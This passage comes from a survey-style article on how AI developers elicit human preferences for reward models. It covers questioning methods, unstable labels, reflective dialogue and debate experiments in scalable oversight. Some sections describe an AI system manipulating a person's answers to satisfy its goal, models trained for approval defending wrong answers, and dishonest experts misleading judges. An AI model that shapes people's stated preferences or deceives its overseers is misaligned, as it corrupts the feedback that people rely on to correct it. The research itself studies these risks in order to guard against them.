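1. The researchers give GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tell it to write the most informative next question. They tested three versions. In one, GPT-4 invents a specific case for the person to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. In another, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. In the third, it asks open questions, such as what the person's hobbies are and why.
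2. The person replies in as much or as little detail as they like, and GPT-4 writes another question. This continues for five minutes.
3. GPT-4 reads the whole transcript along with a new case, and gives the probability that the person would say yes to it.
4. The person judges the same new cases, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Nothing in this procedure changes GPT-4's weights. The transcript does the work that training data would do for a reward model.

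The study had 388 participants and covered three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each combination of method and domain had 19 to 31 participants. For comparison, some participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article domain, others labelled existing articles that the system picked at random or for variety.

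The main score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved over GPT-4's score with no information about the person, and tracked the improvement minute by minute so that faster learning counted for more.

- For articles, all three kinds of question improved significantly on having no information. Open questions did particularly well, and were significantly better than having people label articles.
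- For the loaf of bread, all three kinds again improved significantly on having no information. But the groups were too small to show that yes-or-no questions, which scored higher than written paragraphs, were really better.
- For email addresses, only the invented cases improved significantly on having no information. Written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

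Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written paragraphs in every domain. Overall, GPT-4's questions did better than paragraphs in seven of ten settings when speed mattered, and in six of ten when only the final score did. The advantage was less clear on a measure that depends only on whether the predictions rank the yes cases above the no cases, regardless of how confident they are.

Participants also rated mental effort from 1 to 7. They generally found the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and invented cases and yes-or-no questions easier. People who describe their own preferences also tend to overestimate how complete their description is. In the article domain, average ratings of how well the important points had been covered fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after participants saw the test cases.

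In the article experiment, the system learned more from five minutes of a person answering open questions than from five minutes of labelling. But the labels were yes-or-no judgements of single articles, and Li and colleagues did not test pairwise comparisons.

### Scoring questions before asking them

GATE relies on GPT-4 to judge which questions are informative, while later work calculates this instead. Choudhury and colleagues have the model list hypotheses about the person and discard any that conflict with earlier replies. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions, and the system estimates the expected information gain of each and asks the one with the highest. In games of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the same model to ask good questions. The improvement was smaller but still noticeable when the task was to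 learn a person's taste in films.

*CLAIM* (2026) trains a model to ask questions that reduce uncertainty across several language models. It groups those models' answers to a request by meaning, adds a candidate question and a simulated reply, and measures how much less the answers vary. The questions that reduce the variation most become training data. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask general questions before specific ones, such as asking for a favourite genre before asking about a particular artist. It removes details from a user's profile, starting with the most specific, and teaches the model to recover them in reverse order.

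These methods save the person's time by using more computation. They also depend heavily on simulated users, which makes them hard to compare with GATE. Li and colleagues checked how well GPT-4 could simulate their participants. The methods that worked well on simulated people generally worked well on real people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions.

### Questions that matter for the next decision

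A question can have high expected information gain even if its answer does little to improve the system's response. Learning whether a user prefers British or American spelling might remove a whole bit of uncertainty, but it hardly affects whether a response about two medicines is good. An argument from assistance games starts from this weakness.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the person act. It asks a question when the answer is likely to lead to a higher reward, so it needs no separate goal of learning or asking.

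In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 - θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each is best if θ is between about 0.44 and 0.56, so the robot only needs to determine which of three ranges θ is in, not its exact value.

The person also has a reason to teach. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so somebody working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice literally would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to act differently when they are trying to teach. For the same reason, a labeller might exaggerate a preference to make it clear,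 and a system that takes the label literally will misread it.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, developed the argument with colleagues in a 2020 paper and explained it on the podcast TalkRL. In ordinary reward learning, one part of the system works out what people want and another part acts on the result. The part that asks the questions has no information about which situations will come up. A household robot built this way might sensibly ask when its owner eats dinner, but it might also ask what colour to paint the house and where to hide if aliens land, because all three answers tell it something about what the owner wants. A robot that learns and plans together would ask about aliens only if they seemed likely to arrive.

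Such a robot can also put off a question. In Shah's example, Alice is at the office and wants a pie, but the robot doesn't know which filling she would like. It can make the crust, which is the same for every filling, and ask her when she gets home. In RLHF, the policy can't do this because nobody answers questions while it trains.

The best plan is hard to compute. Shah explains that an ideal assistant would have to track a probability for every reward function a person might have and update all of these probabilities after each action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms with mathematical guarantees for a repeated version of the game, but they assume a finite list of possible preferences and actions.

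Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, get around this by looking only one question ahead. Their method, REVOIR, estimates how much better the final result would be after a reply:

value of asking = expected score after the reply - cost of the question and reply

The system asks a question only if the expected score after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected score of acting now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user asking about the two medicines has weak kidneys. A short answer scores 1 for a healthy user and 0 for one with weak kidneys, so its expected score is 0.9. A cautious answer scores 0.7 and 1, for an expected 0.73. If the system asks about kidneys first, it can always give the right answer and score 1. With a penalty of 0.02, that leaves 0.98, so the system should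 ask. Now suppose the right spelling adds 0.01 to the score. A guess is right half the time, so asking would add only 0.005 on average, which is less than the penalty. The spelling question provides more information than the kidney question (1 bit compared with 0.47), but it doesn't improve the score enough to justify asking.

In REVOIR, a language model guesses what the user might want, writes candidate questions, simulates the replies, and scores the answers it would then give. In one test, a household assistant had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

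On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR with a small language model scored slightly higher than a version of itself that maximised information gain. Answering immediately scored 0.495 out of 1. REVOIR reached 0.537 with about two questions, which brought most of the benefit, and 0.553 with between five and six. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. A simpler method that took a majority vote among 20 drafts scored 0.564 with the same model, but used much more computation.

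When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions because it was often more efficient to answer and wait for a correction. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above low, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning went into polishing its answer. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) also notes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice.

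### Questions that lead the answer

If the system asks the student whether a good answer should mention kidneys, the student will probably say yes, because they learned from the question that kidneys matter. The reply will look clear and confident, so the problem won't show up in the noise term.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions changed people's opinions by comparing people who had answered them with people who had written a paragraph instead. About the same share of each group said yes to each test case, so the questions do not seem to have moved opinion in one direction, but the comparison would not detect changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. The conversations also lasted only five minutes and covered subjects on which most people already have opinions. A change of mind may be a good result in a dialogue meant to help people form a view, but in elicitation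 it means that the system has recorded an opinion it helped to create.

More worryingly, a system could meet its goal better by influencing people's answers. In the online discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a contributor imagines a robot that can deliver to a person's home or, using more energy, to their office. If the robot's goal defines the right place as whichever one the person names when asked, the robot does better by getting the person to say "home".

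In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the person's preference is fixed before the robot does anything, and the reply is only evidence about it. A robot with an accurate model of people would learn nothing from a reply it had forced, so it would gain nothing by forcing one. This protection depends on the model of people, and most preference training has no model of how a question affects the reply. It treats the recorded answer as correct, which is much closer to the delivery robot's situation.

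### Systems that misjudge their own uncertainty

Every method that calculates the value of a question needs sensible starting probabilities. Suppose the four reasons for choosing answer B are equally likely, but the system gives 97% to length and 1% to each of the others. It will calculate that 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain instead of 2, and may stop asking.

Choudhury and colleagues found that language models put too much confidence in a few hypotheses, even with careful prompting. GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier replies, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer. They therefore ask the model for a varied list of hypotheses, remove any that conflict with the replies, and treat the rest as equally likely instead of using the model's probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model rate each guess from 0 to 10, because the probabilities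 that models assign to text can change with typos or length.

These repairs were enough to beat plain prompting by a wide margin in 20 Questions, so the calculation can be useful even when the probabilities are imperfect. But that game has definite answers, and contradictions are easy to spot. It is harder to tell whether liking the kidney warning contradicts wanting a short answer. Reweighting also can't help if the true reason is missing from the list.

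### From one person's answers to a reward model

GATE and its successors mostly learn about one person in order to serve that person. Five minutes of questions are worthwhile because the transcript helps predict that person's opinion of any number of articles. A reward model for a general chatbot, however, has to score answers to every kind of request from every kind of user. The carer's reply about elderly patients helps with questions about medicine, but adds little on poetry or tax.

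The argument about relevance is also weaker in this setting. Alice's robot can tell which questions matter because it has only one pie to make, but a developer who trains a chatbot is preparing for millions of conversations, and almost any preference could matter in some of them. The system can still focus on answers the current policy gives, as in Asghari and colleagues' work, but this rules out far fewer questions than having a single pie to make.

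A developer could use a transcript for general training by having a language model read it and label new outputs as that person would. One interview might then produce thousands of labels, but if the model misread the person, the error would affect all of them. The developer would also still need a way to combine the nurse's labels with the copy-editor's. Li and colleagues predicted individual answers but did not train a policy. Asghari and colleagues did train one, but with comparisons and simulated labellers. Neither experiment shows whether an hour of interviews with real labellers would train a better general model than an hour of their comparisons.

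## Labellers who revise their view while judging

Interviews and comparisons can only record opinions that labellers already have. The copy-editor who called answer B slightly better may never have thought about how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions. If asked, they will form a view on the spot, and might have formed a different one after reading other examples. A developer who gives labellers time to reconsider may get a second view that conflicts with the first, and has to decide which one to train on.

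### Preferences formed on the spot

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often form a preference while they are judging, instead of reporting one they already had. Psychologists call this preference construction.

Some of the evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. The safer bet had an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier one had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But their preferences changed when they were pricing the bets instead of choosing between them. When asked for a selling price, 87% of the people who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

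Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit this result by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labellers who judge chatbot answers rarely work under such conditions. In a book also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) apply the idea to law, marketing and environmental policy.

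*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes people as forming specific preferences from basic values, using whatever cues they find. The copy-editor, for example, may value both safety and brevity without knowing what they imply for a question about headache pills. *Value Elicitation* (Fischhoff, 1991) warns against reading too much into people's answers, as a developer would by treating every click as a settled opinion, or too little, as by throwing away every unstable label.

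Poorly formed views also cause errors that the Bradley–Terry formula does not account for. According to *Knowing What You Want* (1988), questions put to people who don't know what they want can confuse them, suggest a "correct" answer, or make their views seem clearer and more extreme than they are. The formula assumes random errors, which more labels can average out, but more labels won't remove a bias that comes from the question itself.

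### How unstable first labels are

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstable views in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, the study found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

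In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat ratings of the greeting and the reactor differently. They would discard or downweight ratings like those of the greeting, because nobody has much of an opinion about a greeting. A judgement about harm or fairness can draw on real values even if the labeller later changes it, so they would use such ratings with caution and try to improve the question. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably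 have stable views when one answer is clearly better than the other.

In PluriHarms, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the rest did. Part of this gap may come from how consistency is measured, since somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

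The usual accuracy figures may not show how much wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing between a sixth and a third, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The damage was worst when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, where labellers are also most likely to be forming their view while judging.

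### Criteria that change with reading

Labellers also change their standards as they see more outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool called EvalGen, which helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on a task in which the model picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs up or down and chose the criteria the checks should enforce.

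Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

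A labeller who notices a new kind of mistake becomes better informed. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it is harder to justify, though the original rule may have been too strict. In RLHF, a labeller who did this would be most lenient about the mistakes the policy makes most often. The policy also changes during training, so a labeller's early and late judgements may follow different standards, and the reward model would learn a mixture of the two.

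Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. The researchers compare this with teachers who update a marking scheme as they read more work and then regrade. Labellers could do the same, though they would have to judge some outputs twice. One participant admitted to giving two bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones. A developer who checks labellers by repeating items would have mistaken this consistency for a stable opinion.

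*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria people write before seeing model outputs with their revisions afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services spent about ten minutes per task writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three model outputs and spent about fifteen minutes revising. The experts' initial criteria drew heavily on professional standards, such as limits on added sugar in a breakfast cereal. The others paid more attention to plain language and layout. Expertise may therefore give labellers more settled initial criteria. But the researchers asked everybody to refine or add criteria after seeing the outputs, so the study can't show how many would have changed their criteria unprompted. Everybody also saw the same three outputs for each task, and different outputs might have led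 to different changes.

Designers of grading tools have started to plan for labellers who change their views while judging. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) introduces Attune, a tool that has users work out criteria from examples. For numerical scores, users must also compare outputs across score levels to find out how each level differs from the next.

### A dialogue that invites second thoughts

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that encourages people to reconsider. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, or IRDA. Like generative active task elicitation, it uses a language model to learn one person's views through conversation, but it also suggests considerations that the person has not mentioned. In their first study, people taught it what "respectful" behaviour means for a simulated farm worker in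 an orchard:

1. The system sorts a large pool of recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the labeller the most typical recording from each. A few examples can then cover a wide range of behaviour.
2. The labeller says whether the worker is respectful in each recording and explains why in one to three sentences.
3. A language model reads these comments and guesses which features matter to the labeller. It might suggest that the labeller cares about whether the worker stays in its own orchard. It also offers alternatives, such as whether the worker picks up garbage or takes other workers' apples.
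4. The labeller says whether the guess is right and whether the alternatives matter. If their idea of respect has changed, they can return to the first recordings and comment on them again.
5. The language model judges a second pool of recordings, and the system asks the labeller about the one it is least sure of. The reply joins the conversation.
6. The language model becomes the reward model. It reads the whole conversation along with a new recording, and gives a reward of 1 if the behaviour fits the labeller's views and 0 if it does not.

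To choose the recording in step 5, the system calculates:

uncertainty = 1 - |P(respectful) - P(disrespectful)|

The model's uncertainty is 0.9 if it gives the two words probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The full method repeats step 5 until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold. To save time, the studies allowed only one round of revision and one question phase.

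### Dialogue against plain labels

Twenty-one people took part in the orchard study. Another nine discussed what a self-driving car should do when every option harms somebody. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward models and the other 30 to train simple classifiers (small neural networks that learn from labels alone). They also tested a language model given a person's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue.

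| | Orchard, 21 people | Self-driving car, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Classifier trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Classifier trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |
| Average time for 50 labels | 13 min 37 s | 11 min 51 s |

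The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on respectful cases and its accuracy on disrespectful ones, so a model that always gave the more common answer would score 50%. The car figures are ordinary accuracy.

Reflection improved the language model's predictions by 9 points in the orchard study and 12 points in the car study. The gain in the car study is uncertain because only nine people took part, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points.

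In the car study, a classifier trained on 30 plain labels was 14 points more accurate than the model produced by an eighteen-minute dialogue, and the labels took about seven minutes at the average pace. The classifier's task was made easier by its input, a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma. A classifier that had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas reached 67% accuracy, about the same as the dialogue model.

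In the orchard, the dialogue beat the individual classifiers by 9 points, but it took about 16 minutes, twice as long as labelling 30 cases. In the extra eight minutes, each person could have labelled about 29 more. Blair and colleagues did not test classifiers with that many labels, so the study can't show which method is better when both take the same time.

People's disagreement about respect helps explain the different results. Blair and colleagues identified twelve features that participants used to judge respect. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only two people used the same set, so the collective classifier learned nothing useful from the 630 pooled labels. In the car study, eight of the nine participants considered the number of deaths and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law, so one person's labels helped predict another's. Dialogue looks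 most useful when people have unusual criteria and few labels are available.

The dialogues used GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models. A newer model might make better use of the same conversation, so repeating the car study with one could narrow the gap. Blair and colleagues also did not train an agent on their reward models.

### What produced the gain

Only seven of the 21 people in the orchard study and one of the nine in the car study went back to revise their first comments. Blair and colleagues suggest that reflection also helps people explain views they already hold. Another possibility is that the language model simply had more text to work with. A fair test would give the other version extra comments of the same length, written without suggestions from the system.

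The timing of the test labels is a larger problem. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the same studies, explains that the version without reflection used only the comments participants made before the system offered suggestions. Participants gave the test labels after the whole dialogue. Suppose somebody first judged respect by whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and began to care about garbage when the system mentioned it. The version without reflection would lose points for failing to predict an opinion the person did not yet have when making those comments. The gains of 9 and 12 points may therefore reflect both better explanations and changed opinions.

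### Labellers who talk to each other first

Labellers can also change their minds after talking to each other. The nurse could tell the copy-editor, the carer and the student why kidneys matter before anybody records a choice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the effect of such discussion on training as an open question. It cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can greatly affect a group's accuracy. That is a reason to test discussion among labellers, whose task differs from the one in the study.

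The benefit of discussion depends on who persuades whom. Suppose a nurse judges medical answers correctly 95% of the time and four other people each do so 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote without discussion will be right about 80% of the time. If the group talks and everyone defers to the nurse, accuracy rises to 95%. If everyone defers to the most confident of the other four, it falls to 60%. All five labels agree in both cases, so a developer can't use agreement to tell whether the discussion helped.

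Wu tested thirteen language models as judges and put explicit social pressure on them to change their choices. The median model did so 91% of the time. People may yield less often, but the result is a warning against using AI models as extra members of a discussion group.

To distinguish learning from conformity, a developer could have labellers record a choice privately before the discussion and again afterwards. On questions with known answers, the developer can then count how many people moved from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The training data should also reflect that labels given after a discussion are less independent. If five people follow one speaker, entering their labels as five separate judgements gives that speaker's opinion far too much weight in the reward model.

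Discussion also takes a lot of time. If five people discuss one pair for three minutes, they use fifteen minutes of labelling time between them. AISI asks whether extra time to reflect is worth collecting less training data, and points to research suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices. By that reasoning, a developer should save discussion for pairs of medium difficulty, especially where one labeller is likely to know something the others don't.

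### Better informed, or led to an answer?

Participants in the orchard study told interviewers that the system had affected what they meant by respect. Its suggestions helped two participants narrow down what to consider and led two others to think about respect in new ways. At least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection works. A sceptic could take the same interviews as evidence that the system supplied part of the opinion it was supposed to measure.

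People can accept a false account of their own choices. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their decisions. Four times for each person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

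Ordinary labelling software doesn't swap the answers, so the experiment does not mean that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong. The swap was hard to spot because people could no longer see the two answers side by side. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some form of awareness. The result still matters for IRDA, in which people see the system's guess at their criteria and say whether it is right. If the guess is wrong, some of them may agree with it and then explain why.

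Defenders of reflection can reply that outside influences shape first impressions too. If people construct preferences when asked, the order of the answers and the wording of the question will already have affected the first label. Labellers who have considered several alternatives have had a chance to notice what they first missed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and recommends influencing labellers deliberately. The researchers changed the question so that the labels would fit the formula used in training, and in some settings this improved the learned reward.

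However, teaching people how to report a judgement is different from changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system could take the delivery robot's shortcut and satisfy people by shaping what they ask for. A language model that suggests the same considerations to thousands of labellers could also push them all in one direction. Without the suggestions, their first impressions might have contained just as many errors, but at least some would have cancelled each other out.

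Asking labellers to judge the same pairs again a week later, without the system's help, would provide some evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that plain labels also shift within days, so labels from a reflective method should be clearly more stable than plain labels collected on the same pairs. If the revised opinions disappear within a week, the dialogue probably had only a passing influence. Lasting opinions are harder to interpret, because an opinion that somebody else planted can also last. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions.

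A developer could test the system's influence more directly by slanting its prompts. For the medicine question, the developer could randomly assign each labeller to one of three dialogues. One would suggest a balanced set of considerations, another only reasons to prefer cautious answers, and the third only reasons to prefer short ones. All the labellers would then judge the same new pairs alone. Suppose they choose the cautious answer 60% of the time after the balanced dialogue, 75% after the cautious one and 45% after the short one. The choice of suggestions would account for the 30-point spread, and the developer could not treat the 60% as the labellers' own opinion. If all three groups stayed close to 60%, the suggestions would have had little influence. A fourth group that only reread the answers for the same amount of time would show how much of any change came from thinking longer.

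A slant test can show that the system changed people's views, but not that it changed them for the worse. Some of the pairs need known answers to show that. If the nurse's point about kidneys is correct, a dialogue that mentions it should make labels more accurate, and a dialogue that argues for a false claim should not make them less accurate. Experiments on debate measure changes of mind against known answers in much the same way.

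Blair and colleagues did not run a delay test or a slant test, though neither would take very much of labellers' time. Their orchard procedure took about half an hour per person, including the 50 labels. With 60 people in each of the three slanted or balanced groups, the first session would take about 90 hours in total, and repeating the labels a week later would take about 40 more.

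## Questions the labeller puts to the model

The student who chose answer B could not tell whether kidneys matter when somebody takes medicine Q. Letting the student ask the model could help, because a question can address the specific point a labeller doubts without going over the whole answer again. But the reply comes from the model being judged. If the model is wrong about kidneys, it will probably repeat the mistake, and training for approval may have made it good at defending its answers.

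In their 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants could ask it anything while answering hard multiple-choice questions, some on academic and professional subjects and others on long passages they had little time to read. They did better than the chatbot alone and people without it, but worse than experts. This is encouraging, but the chatbot had not been set up to mislead anyone. The experiment also had no group that saw the chatbot's answers without being able to question it, so we can't tell how much asking questions helped.

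### Consultancy and debate, turn by turn

Later researchers made the test harder by using experts who sometimes argue for the wrong answer. In these experiments the labeller is usually called a judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test built on long passages. The experts, mostly student debaters from New York University, could read the whole story. They stood in for future AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

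In a consultancy, the judge questions a single expert:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and gives each a probability.
2. The researchers assign the expert one answer at random, so the expert argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge doesn't know which it is.
3. The expert writes up to 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 may be quotations from the story. The software highlights exact quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine.
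4. The judge asks questions or comments, updates the probabilities, and either ends the session or continues for another round.

In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. Each may write half as much, so the judge reads the same amount per round. They write their opening statements at the same time, and then the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. The judge sees the two replies only after both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write theirs.

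Judges earned points by this rule:

score = log2(final probability of the right answer) - 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stops immediately with 90% confidence in an answer scores -0.15 if right and -3.32 if wrong. Stopping at 50% scores -1 either way. For a judge whose probabilities are accurate, another round is worthwhile only if its expected information gain is more than 0.05 bits. The rule therefore weighs the judge's time against the information gained, which a scheme for collecting labels also has to do.

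Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The gap in scores was larger, with consultancies averaging -1.24. Judges in consultancies would have scored better by answering 50% and stopping before they asked anything, because they were overconfident and the scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes.

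Judges could ask questions in both set-ups, so the 10-point difference in accuracy measures the value of having an opponent, not of asking questions. The comparison is also imperfect because Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates.

### Why questioning one expert can fail

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. A consultant hiding a passage can reply that nothing in the story contradicts the answer, and an honest consultant may say the same.

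A question is useful only if honest and dishonest consultants tend to respond to it differently. Suppose the judge asks for a supporting quotation. Honest consultants can find a convincing one 80% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time, because most stories contain something that looks right out of context. If the judge initially thinks the consultant is 50% likely to be honest, a convincing quotation raises that to only 57%. The expected information gain is about 0.03 bits, less than the scoring rule's penalty for a round.

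The judge's task is easier in a debate because the opponent has read the story and wants to expose the hidden passage, but the judge has to give the opponent time to do so. A third of the mistakes in debates, about eight out of only about two dozen, came from stopping too early. In 25% of the mistakes the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8% immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct judgements more highly.

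Consultancy is a deliberately harsh test, because the consultant is right only half the time, while an ordinary chatbot may be right much more often. Critics object that this can make debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of judges who favour what they already believe, points to a stronger comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. Some of debate's advantage may come just from the judge hearing both sides.

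### Debates with and without interruptions

An earlier experiment suggested that judges might need to ask questions for debate to work. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges written arguments for both answers and a counter-argument to each. The judges could also look at the story for up to five minutes, but they could not question the writers. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the quoted extracts and the story, which was not a significant difference.

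Michael and colleagues give three possible reasons why their debates worked better. Their judges could ask questions, their debaters always had to expect another round, and their judges could not skim the story for themselves.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of questions directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judges, but the experts were copies of the language model GPT-4-Turbo. In each of three rounds, a debater could write 150 words and a consultant 300. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% in a separate test without any expert.

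Khan and colleagues ran two versions of the debate. In the static version, human judges read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In the interactive version, after each of the first two rounds, judges could ask for clarification, point to a sub-problem or question either debater. Accuracy was the same in both versions. The researchers call this surprising, because interaction should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

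In debates on 400 questions, letting a language model interrupt lowered the accuracy of every model that judged the debates.

### Explaining the null result

The judges had only two chances to interrupt with questions. The debaters' word limit stayed the same, so a debater who answered a question had less space for other evidence. In a survey during the pilot phase, 44% of the judges who replied said more than three rounds would be useful.

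The 88% accuracy in static debates also left little room for improvement, since people who had read the stories were right 89% of the time on a slightly harder set of questions. Small gains would have been hard to detect too. If about half of the 953 judgements were on debates, split evenly between the two versions, chance alone could hide a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

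The judges' mistakes suggest another explanation. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong judgement. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had used the evidence poorly, often by missing a decisive quotation. A judge who has never read the story is unlikely to ask for that quotation. The debater had failed to address a concern the judge raised in only 5% of the failed debates. The opponent may also have already asked most of the useful questions, since it could see where the other side's case was weak.

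This result applies to questions in a debate and does not show that questioning a single model is useless, because Khan and colleagues did not test a consultancy without questions. In their static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person judged the transcript afterwards. People who asked their own questions did not do significantly better than people who read the AI's questions and the replies. If that holds more widely, a developer could save labellers time by having an AI system ask the questions.

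Some indirect evidence suggests that questions help against a lone expert. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, AI judges became more accurate, mostly because the consultants who argued for wrong answers became less persuasive. More rounds of debate did not help. The researchers suspect that repeated questioning made the judges less inclined to agree with the consultant, but longer consultancies also contained more evidence, which may explain part of the gain.

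The type of task also matters. In these experiments, the judges lacked information that quotations could supply. The student might have the information but not understand, for example, what the warning about kidneys means. Asking a question could clear that up even if the model offered no new evidence. Reading tests with hidden stories show little about this use of questions.

### Judges who already have an opinion

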